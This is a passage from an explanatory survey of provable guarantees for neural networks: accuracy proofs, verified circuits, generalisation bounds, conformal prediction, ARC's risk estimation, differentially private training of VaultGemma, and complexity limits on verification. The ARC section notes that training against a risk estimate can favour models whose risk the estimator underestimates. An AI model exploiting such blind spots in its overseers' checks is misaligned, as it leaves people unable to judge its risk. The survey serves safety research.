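| 4 | 99.9% | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

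The subcubic results depend on how the proof combines its separate bounds. Adding the worst cases of two parts ignores any cancellation between them, just as interval bounds ignore that x + (−x) is always zero. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before bounding both. For lists of four, this raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

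They tried 102 proof strategies. The strategies whose proofs grow most slowly with network size proved an accuracy of only about 28%. With a vocabulary of 64, these strategies took at least as much computation as the 70.2% proof, and they would save time only on larger networks.

### Why small errors accumulate

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. This product almost perfectly follows the simple pattern that larger numbers get more attention. A short proof would extract the main pattern from each matrix and bound the effect of the rest, without computing the full product.

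In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder shifts the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. Moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the remainder is harmless. But the cheaper the method, the harder this is to prove:

| How the proof bounds the remainder | Bound | Equivalent steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
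| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method without the full product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factor of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Pass a bound through one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart, so the bound of 97 does not even exclude a network that pays most attention to the smallest number. Using it instead of the bound of 5.67 lowers the proven accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

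As with Lipschitz bounds, multiplying separate bounds combines worst cases that may never occur together. The remainders look like random noise, whose worst cases rarely coincide, but a proof can't assume that. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such noise doesn't build up. If so, understanding the network better would not shorten the proof.

### From hand-written to automatic proofs

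Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a network with a ReLU layer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that each of the layer's 512 neurons computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the total approximates an integral whose exact value gives the right scores. They used this to prove that the layer's relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on which of the network's four main frequencies one considers. The true error is 3% to 5%. The bound is below 100%, so it is not vacuous, but it is more than ten times the true error. It also applies to the layer's output, not to the share of answers the network gets right.

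Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. For the proof, they build an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the real one works. The idealised network is so symmetric that running it on one input shows how far the right answer's score leads every wrong one's on all inputs. For example, if the lead is 5 and the differences between the two networks' scores can change it by at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

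This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It proved nothing for about half, and many of those worked differently from the explanation. An earlier published explanation of the same task gave a bound of 0% for every network. The method is therefore a strict test of whether researchers understand a network, but it saved little time here, taking 0.75 seconds per proof compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force.

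People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method and applies it to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few features. If ε is the error of this description at one layer, the proof bounds the error at the next layer by

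Kε + e,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz bound and e is the new error that the layer adds. With K = 2 and e = 1, the bounds after four layers are 1, 3, 7 and 15. For the whole story-writing model, the bound is vacuous, although bounds for single ReLU layers are not.

Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing this when training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's descriptions about 20% less accurate.

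### Circuits with proven agreement

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly accounts for the network's behaviour on some task. Researchers normally test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the outputs agree. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, much like the two copies in fairness proofs. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a fixed tolerance for every image in a small region around each sample.

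The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the proof still succeeds. Components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. In the table, "agreement" is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. TaxiNet contains images for steering a taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Components, sampling | Agreement, sampling | Components, proof | Agreement, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
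|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but the sampling search takes less than a second. The proofs hold for every image in the regions, so they do not bound average accuracy. They also show only that the circuit behaves like the network, which may be wrong.

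Removing components one at a time can leave a circuit larger than necessary. If two components have effects that cancel, removing either one changes the output, so the search keeps both, although it could remove the pair. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They also give conditions that guarantee this property, including letting the values of the removed components vary instead of fixing them.

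### Generalisation bounds

All the accuracy proofs above concern a known, finite set of inputs. Nobody can list the texts that a language model may have to continue. A generalisation bound starts from the error on the training data and limits the expected error on new data from the same distribution. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this one, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

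R ≤ R̂ + Δ√((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / (2m)).

R̂ is the average error on m independent training examples, R is the expected error on a new one, and Δ is the range of possible errors (1 if an answer is either right or wrong). P is the probability assigned to this network before seeing the data. Networks with shorter descriptions get a higher P. If C bits are enough to describe the network, log(1/P) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C.

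Suppose a compressed network takes 1 million bits, the training set has 10 million documents and δ = 0.05. Then log(1/P) is about 693,175 and log(1/δ) is 3, so the second term is

√(693,178 / 20,000,000) = 0.186.

If the network gets 70% of the next words wrong in its training documents, its expected error on new documents is at most 88.6%. This guarantee is weak, but it is better than random guessing among 50,000 words, which would be wrong 99.998% of the time. Without compression, a network with 100 million 16-bit parameters takes 1.6 billion bits. The second term is then 7.4, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

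A held-out test set usually gives a much tighter guarantee. If the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, one can set P = 1. With 10,000 independent test examples, the second term is √(3 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. Generalisation bounds are mainly of interest because they help to explain why training works at all, since a network that had only memorised its data would be hard to compress.

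### What the bounds for language models cover

To get a small enough C, Lotfi and colleagues start from random weights and let training change them only in a small number of directions. They also mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, because a language model's usual loss has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a 10% share for the uniform distribution, every word gets a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, so the loss on a word can't exceed about 18.9 bits.

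"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" gives the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with over 800 million parameters. The bounds were better for larger models. They limit the compressed and smoothed model's average error in predicting the next token in documents from the training distribution. They do not show that the text the model writes is true or safe.

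Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) report in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that the compressed models also wrote poor text. Their newer bounds count tokens instead of documents. Because tokens in a text depend on each other, the bounds use martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. If the 10 million documents in the example contain 9 billion tokens, using the token count for m reduces the second term from 18.6 to 0.6 percentage points. Even the uncompressed network would then have a second term of only 25 points. With milder compression, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that people use in practice. But these bounds concern new tokens that follow contexts in the training data, which is a narrower guarantee than one for new documents.

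### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee for any model by letting it return a set of answers. One runs the trained model on n calibration examples that it has not seen. Each example gets a score s that is higher the worse the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores. For a new input x, the system returns every answer y whose score is at most q, and

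P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q = 0.7, the system returns every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.35 for wolf and 0.15 for cat, the system returns "dog or wolf".

The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9, or more if there are ties. The method requires running the model once on each calibration example, with no retraining. At run time, it adds only one comparison for each possible answer.

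A bad model produces large prediction sets, which are less useful. The guarantee also covers only the average over all inputs. If 90% of the photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, coverage of 98% for dogs and 18% for cats still averages 90%. The proof no longer applies if the data change after calibration, for example because of a new camera.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one might deal with accumulating errors by estimating the typical case instead of proving the worst one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their study, works on such estimates. ARC defines a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that estimates the value of a mathematical expression, treating quantities as independent until given an argument that they are related. For example, 100 errors of +1 or −1 can add up to 100, but if they are independent,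 the total is typically about 10.

The function from the introduction, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), shows how this could work for a network. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the two neurons have averages of 1 and 0.25, so the average of f is exactly 0.75. If a second layer then computes ReLU(f(x) − 0.5), the true average of its output is 0.3125. We can estimate this average without running the network by treating f(x) as normally distributed. If we also assume the two neurons are independent, the estimate is 0.41. Accounting for their correlation improves it to 0.29. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a more elaborate version, called cumulant propagation, which passes an approximate probability distribution through the whole network.

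Such estimates are meant to account for rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures. Exactly counting the inputs that violate a property is intractable in general, but an algorithm that works from the weights might detect what could cause the failure. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

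ARC therefore aims to outperform random sampling, a goal set out in *Competing with sampling*. *Low probability estimation* describes the underlying conjecture that, for any quantity random sampling can estimate, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC has outperformed sampling for wide feed-forward networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists very deep, narrow and trained networks as open problems. ARC expects that estimates for trained networks will require the training history, because training creates structure that random weights lack.

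An estimate of this kind has no bound on its error. The calculation that gave 0.29 does not show how far it is from 0.3125. It is also unclear what conditions a good estimator must satisfy. ARC's researchers tried to define them through accuracy, but ran into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments and left the question open. Training against an estimate makes both problems worse, because it favours models whose risk the estimator underestimates. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays reliable during such training, as well as a mathematical definition of which outputs count as catastrophic.

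## A language model trained with a privacy guarantee

Besides the bounds on how well a language model predicts text, there are guarantees about how it is trained. Language models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word, including personal details such as phone numbers. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, with a proof that limits how much any single passage of its training text could have influenced it. The proof therefore limits the risk of reproduction for text that appears only once in the training data.

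### Differential privacy

The proof uses differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

For a neural network, the result is the full set of trained weights.

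Suppose one record contains a phone number, and a model trained without that record would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing the number in reply to some prompt. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the record can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The δ allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a value below one divided by the number of records.

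The guarantee is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. A guess at a person's month of birth is right about 8% of the time, and with ε = 2 that person's record could raise this to 62%. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that, if δ = 0, one record can raise the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). For ε = 2 this limit is 0.76, which would allow a rise from 12% to 88%, for example.

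The guarantee holds even if an attacker has the weights, knows the training method and controls all the other records. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the post-processing rule, under which no later computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The guarantee therefore covers everything the model writes and, unlike a verifier's proof, still holds after further training on other data.

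### Private gradient descent

One could train a network normally and add noise to the finished weights. Abadi and colleagues reject this because nobody has a useful bound on how much one record can change those weights. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. They instead limit each record's influence at every training step:

1. Choose a random batch, in which each record appears with the same small probability q.
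2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

For example, let C = 1 and suppose a network with two weights has gradients of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) for two records. Their lengths are 5 and 0.5, so the algorithm shortens the first to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and the sum is (0.9, 1.2). Removing the first record would leave a sum of (0.3, 0.4), a change of length 1. No record can change the sum by more than that. Adding noise with σ = 4 makes the two sums hard to tell apart.

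A program called a privacy accountant then computes the total ε for all steps. Adding up the ε of each step would be valid but far too pessimistic, because the random losses of privacy partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues obtained a tighter bound than earlier theorems by using the exact distribution of the noise. For q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, their accountant gives ε = 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training.

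### Why the proof scales

The accountant's calculation uses only q, σ, δ and the number of steps, not the architecture or the data, so it is the same for a billion parameters as for ten. A verifier, by contrast, has to analyse what the network computes, and each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Generalisation bounds also apply to large language models, but they weaken as the network's description gets longer. Gradient clipping resembles a hard constraint because it works for any weights, but it constrains the training updates instead of the outputs.

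Network size still affects accuracy. The noise in a billion coordinates forms a vector about 31,600 (√1,000,000,000) times as long as the noise in one coordinate. The records' gradients have to outweigh this noise, which requires very large batches.

The proof also depends on developers following the procedure exactly, which nobody can confirm by examining the weights. For instance, the best accounting assumes that each record enters a batch independently, so batch sizes vary. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) reports that Google first used uniform batches and later switched to this kind of sampling, padding or trimming the batches to a fixed size. In October 2026, Google's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for federated learning, which trains a model on data from many users' devices. Outsiders can verify the system's privacy guarantees.

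### VaultGemma

The technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), also titled *VaultGemma*, gives these figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit protected | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Noise, σ | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips |

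The data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch, and training uses it about four times. With σ below 1, the noise alone would give a sequence little protection. Much of the protection comes from the sampling, because any given sequence is absent from almost every batch.

The total noise vector is about 19,400 times as long as the limit C. If all the gradients in a batch pointed the same way, their sum could be 517,989 times as long as C, so the noise is about 4% of the largest possible signal. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise would be 19 times the largest possible signal.

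### How compute, data and privacy trade off

Google chose these settings with the help of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. Their formulas use the number of parameters, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio σ/B, where B is the batch size. A privacy accountant can compute the ratio that a given ε requires without training a model.

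Larger batches at first reduce this ratio. But they also use each record more often, so beyond some point σ has to rise too. For that case, a theorem by Abadi and colleagues gives a sufficient σ of c(B/N)√(T log(1/δ))/ε, where N is the number of records, T the number of steps and c a constant. Dividing by B gives

σ/B = c√(T log(1/δ)) / (εN).

B no longer appears, so a larger batch does not help. Only more data, weaker privacy or fewer steps can reduce the noise.

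Extra computation can therefore stop being useful, which does not happen in the usual scaling laws. McKenna and colleagues predict that with 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Private models should also be much smaller, with a best size at 10²² operations of about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. In their examples, training with settings chosen this way reached a similar loss with 5 to 100 times less computation than training with simpler choices.

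VaultGemma was probably limited by computation rather than data. McKenna and colleagues cite a rough rule that the benefit of larger batches fades as the batch size B approaches N√(ε/T). For VaultGemma, that threshold is about 57 million sequences, 110 times the batch size Google used.

Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for training without privacy. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a non-private model of about 50 billion parameters at the usual ratio. The extra computation comes mainly from the number of examples processed, whereas in certified training it comes from computing bounds and running attacks. The finished model runs at normal speed.

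### Accuracy lost

The technical report compares VaultGemma with GPT-2, released in 2019, and with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without a privacy guarantee. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than VaultGemma, which follows Gemma 2.

| Benchmark | Task | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | Easier science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% | 25% |
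| ARC-C | Harder science questions | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% | 50% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported | 33% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia without answer choices | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% | about 0% |

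Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. GPT-2's score on ARC-C is higher than Gemma 3's, which is surprising and may be an error. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, the benchmark that depends most on remembering particular facts.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by asking models to write Wikipedia articles. Another language model then checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the articles did not exist when it was trained. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic checker agreed only weakly to moderately with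 human raters on whether the source supported a claim. When VaultGemma had failed to learn a fact, it often wrote a false claim rather than leaving the fact out.

### Repeated text

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or approximate copies, while every non-private Gemma model produced some.

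Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested the models on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. In a separate test with 200 prompts, VaultGemma twice wrote contact details that matched real people, but Diwan and colleagues could not check whether these came from its training data.

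The two results are compatible because the guarantee treats each copy of a passage as a separate record. For k copies, the simplest bound replaces ε with kε. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and e^(7 × 2) is about 1.2 million. For a secret in such a document, this bound would allow a one-in-a-million chance to rise to near certainty. Che and colleagues prove that the simple bound overstates the risk when δ = 0, but the exact limit also loosens as the number of copies grows.

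A person's details can also appear in many documents, or in several sequences of one long document. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain relevant information. They recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when it is clear which data belong to which user. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because Google reused one it had built without differential privacy.

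A model needs some of this repetition to learn facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less it learned none. These thresholds do not apply to VaultGemma, which learned some facts with ε = 2 because it had far more data and much larger batches.

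### Larger models and cheaper methods in 2026

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model with private pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first with a billion parameters, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example in September 2026. Much recent work instead makes private training more efficient.

The main bottleneck is computing and clipping a separate gradient for each example, according to *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026). Clipping requires only the gradient's length, which *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) estimates from about 32 random projections. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a full gradient has 4 million numbers per example. An existing shortcut, ghost clipping, compares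 pairs of tokens and needs 200 million numbers for a text of 10,000 tokens. The random projections need about 320,000. If the method underestimates a gradient's length, the clipped gradient can still exceed the limit, so the privacy proof has to allow for estimation errors, but this requires little extra noise. In fine-tuning a billion-parameter Llama model, the method used up to 40% less memory and halved the computation for the largest linear layer, with no loss of accuracy.

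Another approach cancels part of the noise in later steps so that it does less harm. Suppose two steps add independent noise z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, for a total variance of 2. If the second step adds z₂ − 0.5z₁ instead, the total noise is 0.5z₁ + z₂, with variance 1.25. Keeping the same privacy then requires somewhat larger noise, which offsets part of the reduction. Earlier methods of this kind had to store noise vectors as large as the model. *DP-λCGD* (2026), by Kalinin and colleagues, cancels noise only from the previous step and needs almost no extra memory. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) extends the method to several earlier steps.

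Developers can also tune the learning rate on a small model. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual rules for transferring it to a larger model fail, because the noise grows with a layer's width while the clipped gradient does not. The paper's method gives the small model the same ratio of noise to signal as the large one, so if the large model is four times as wide, the small one trains with twice the noise.

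Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented private fine-tuning on a company's own data as the practical use of these tools. This protects only the fine-tuning data, and the VaultGemma technical report warns that the original model may already have memorised personal information. Adding privacy can also remove the benefit of fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on articles about AI systems that were newer than its training data. The share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy and to 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

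## What theory rules out, and properties that cannot yet be written down

A verifier, unlike the privacy proof for VaultGemma, has to examine what the trained network computes. Complexity theory limits how well any algorithm can do this, whereas the limits on interval bounds apply only to one proof method and the size bounds for monotone networks only to one kind of network.

### How a formula becomes a network

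The standard hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, every variable is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with four variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄).

3-SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast algorithm for finding solutions would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

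Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The second clause fails only if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. In that case ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1, and for all other combinations of zeros and ones it is 0. The other clauses have similar penalties, which gives the network

N(x) = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| + |x₄ − ½| − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has one hidden layer of 11 neurons. If every input lies in [0, 1], each absolute value is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when its input is 0 or 1. So N(x) is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when all inputs are 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, while (0, 0, 0, 0) breaks the first clause and gives 1. The specification "N(x) < 2 for all inputs in [0, 1]" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a complete verifier could solve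 any 3-SAT puzzle this way.

The absolute values exclude fractions. Without them, setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every clause of every puzzle, because three halves add up to more than 1. In the original proof by Katz and colleagues, published with Reluplex, the test for zeros and ones also accepted ½, so even a puzzle without a solution would have passed. A later version fixed the test, and Sälzer and Lange give another fix.

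Sälzer and Lange also repair the argument that deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and checking it, but an input can contain real numbers with infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. The remaining problem is a linear program, and if it has a solution, it has one with a short description.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with rational weights, exact arithmetic and linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Bollig notes that proving there is none is coNP-complete. The problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

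These results concern the hardest networks of each size. Unless P equals NP, the theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, though an incomplete verifier can still be fast because it may leave hard problems undecided. A trained network need not be among the hardest, as the high success rates in the 2026 competition show. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports a complete proof for a large image classifier on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and identifies graphics memory as the practical bottleneck.

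### Counting counterexamples

The example puzzle has ten solutions among its 16 combinations of true and false, so the specification has ten counterexamples. Counting the counterexamples of such networks means counting the solutions of 3-SAT puzzles, which is complete for #P, a class of counting problems. A theorem that Toda published in 1991 implies that a fast method for these problems would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and coNP. Counting is therefore probably much harder than finding one counterexample.

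In a continuous region, we would measure the share of the volume that violates the specification. Suppose a steep ramp on each input turns almost every value below ½ into 0 and almost every value above it into 1. The violating share is then almost exactly 10/16, or 62.5%. With n variables, computing this share to within about 2^(−n) is as hard as counting the solutions.

Rough estimates are much easier, since testing 10,000 random inputs usually gives the share that violate the property to within one percentage point. But telling whether that share is zero or just tiny can be as hard as the original search for a counterexample.

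### Other activations and unlimited sequences

An algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network that can be written with linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Bollig shows this by translating the whole network into a formula of linear arithmetic. This covers questions more complicated than whether a counterexample exists, such as whether every possible output has an input that produces it.

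Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for networks that also use the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic version of ReLU. These activations can express the exponential function, so the question is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open question about arithmetic with exponentials. A verifier can still prove many properties of these networks using sound bounds.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep an internal state. No algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence brings the output to at least ½. In the proof Bollig presents, a network stores an entire text in one number p, which starts at 0. Reading a binary digit u changes p to (p + u)/2, so reading 1, 0 and 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, which in binary are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.101. With two such numbers, a network can compare texts of any length and encode Post's correspondence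 problem, a matching puzzle that no algorithm solves in general. The proof requires exact arithmetic, but a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so a network using such numbers would soon lose the earliest symbols.

### Transformers

For transformers, theorists usually study satisfiability, or whether the network accepts at least one text. If accepting a text represents violating a rule, this is the search for a counterexample.

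*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no information about word order. This means no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. When attention gives every token the same weight, it computes each token's share of the text, which lets the network check polynomial conditions on the token counts. For example, it could accept exactly the texts in which the counts a and b of two tokens satisfy a² − 2b² = 1, such as a text with a = 3 and b = 2. Undecidability then follows from Yuri Matiyasevich's 1970 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. The transformer result requires numerical precision that grows with the length of the text, though only logarithmically.

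Fixed precision makes the problem decidable but still very hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that it is NEXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case it takes exponential time even for a machine that always guesses correctly. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies hard attention, in which each position copies from the single position with the highest score. It proves that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, so it can require exponential memory. Deciding whether two of them always give the same answer is equally hard.

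The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues uses transformers that accept only extremely long texts. An accepted text must contain a binary counter that runs 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on. At each number, the network uses attention to look up the previous one and checks that the new number is larger by one. With an n-digit counter, the text needs about 2ⁿ entries. They then arrange many such counters as the rows of a grid, which gives a network of moderate size whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 6 that is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ symbols, too many for any test set to contain the text.

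Letting a model write intermediate steps expands what it can compute. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers with unlimited chains of thought and information about relative positions can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every such transformer whether it ever finishes.

| Network | Numbers | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, feed-forward | Exact fractions | Is there a counterexample? | NP-complete |
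| ReLU, feed-forward | Exact fractions | How many counterexamples are there? | #P-hard |
| Recurrent | Exact fractions | Does any sequence bring the output to ½? | Undecidable |
| Softmax transformer with two attention layers | Precision grows with the text | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Hard-attention transformer | Fixed precision | Does it accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Any computable format | Does it accept any text up to a given length? | Decidable, but at least NP-hard |

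A deployed language model has fixed precision and a maximum text length, so the undecidability results do not apply to it directly. In principle, one could try every text, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) tries to avoid this search by converting the model into a simpler machine for which many algorithms exist. But the conversion needs a table with as many entries as the vocabulary size raised to the power 2θ, where θ sets how much of the model's behaviour the method keeps. With this vocabulary and θ = 3, the table would have about 4 × 10³⁰ entries.

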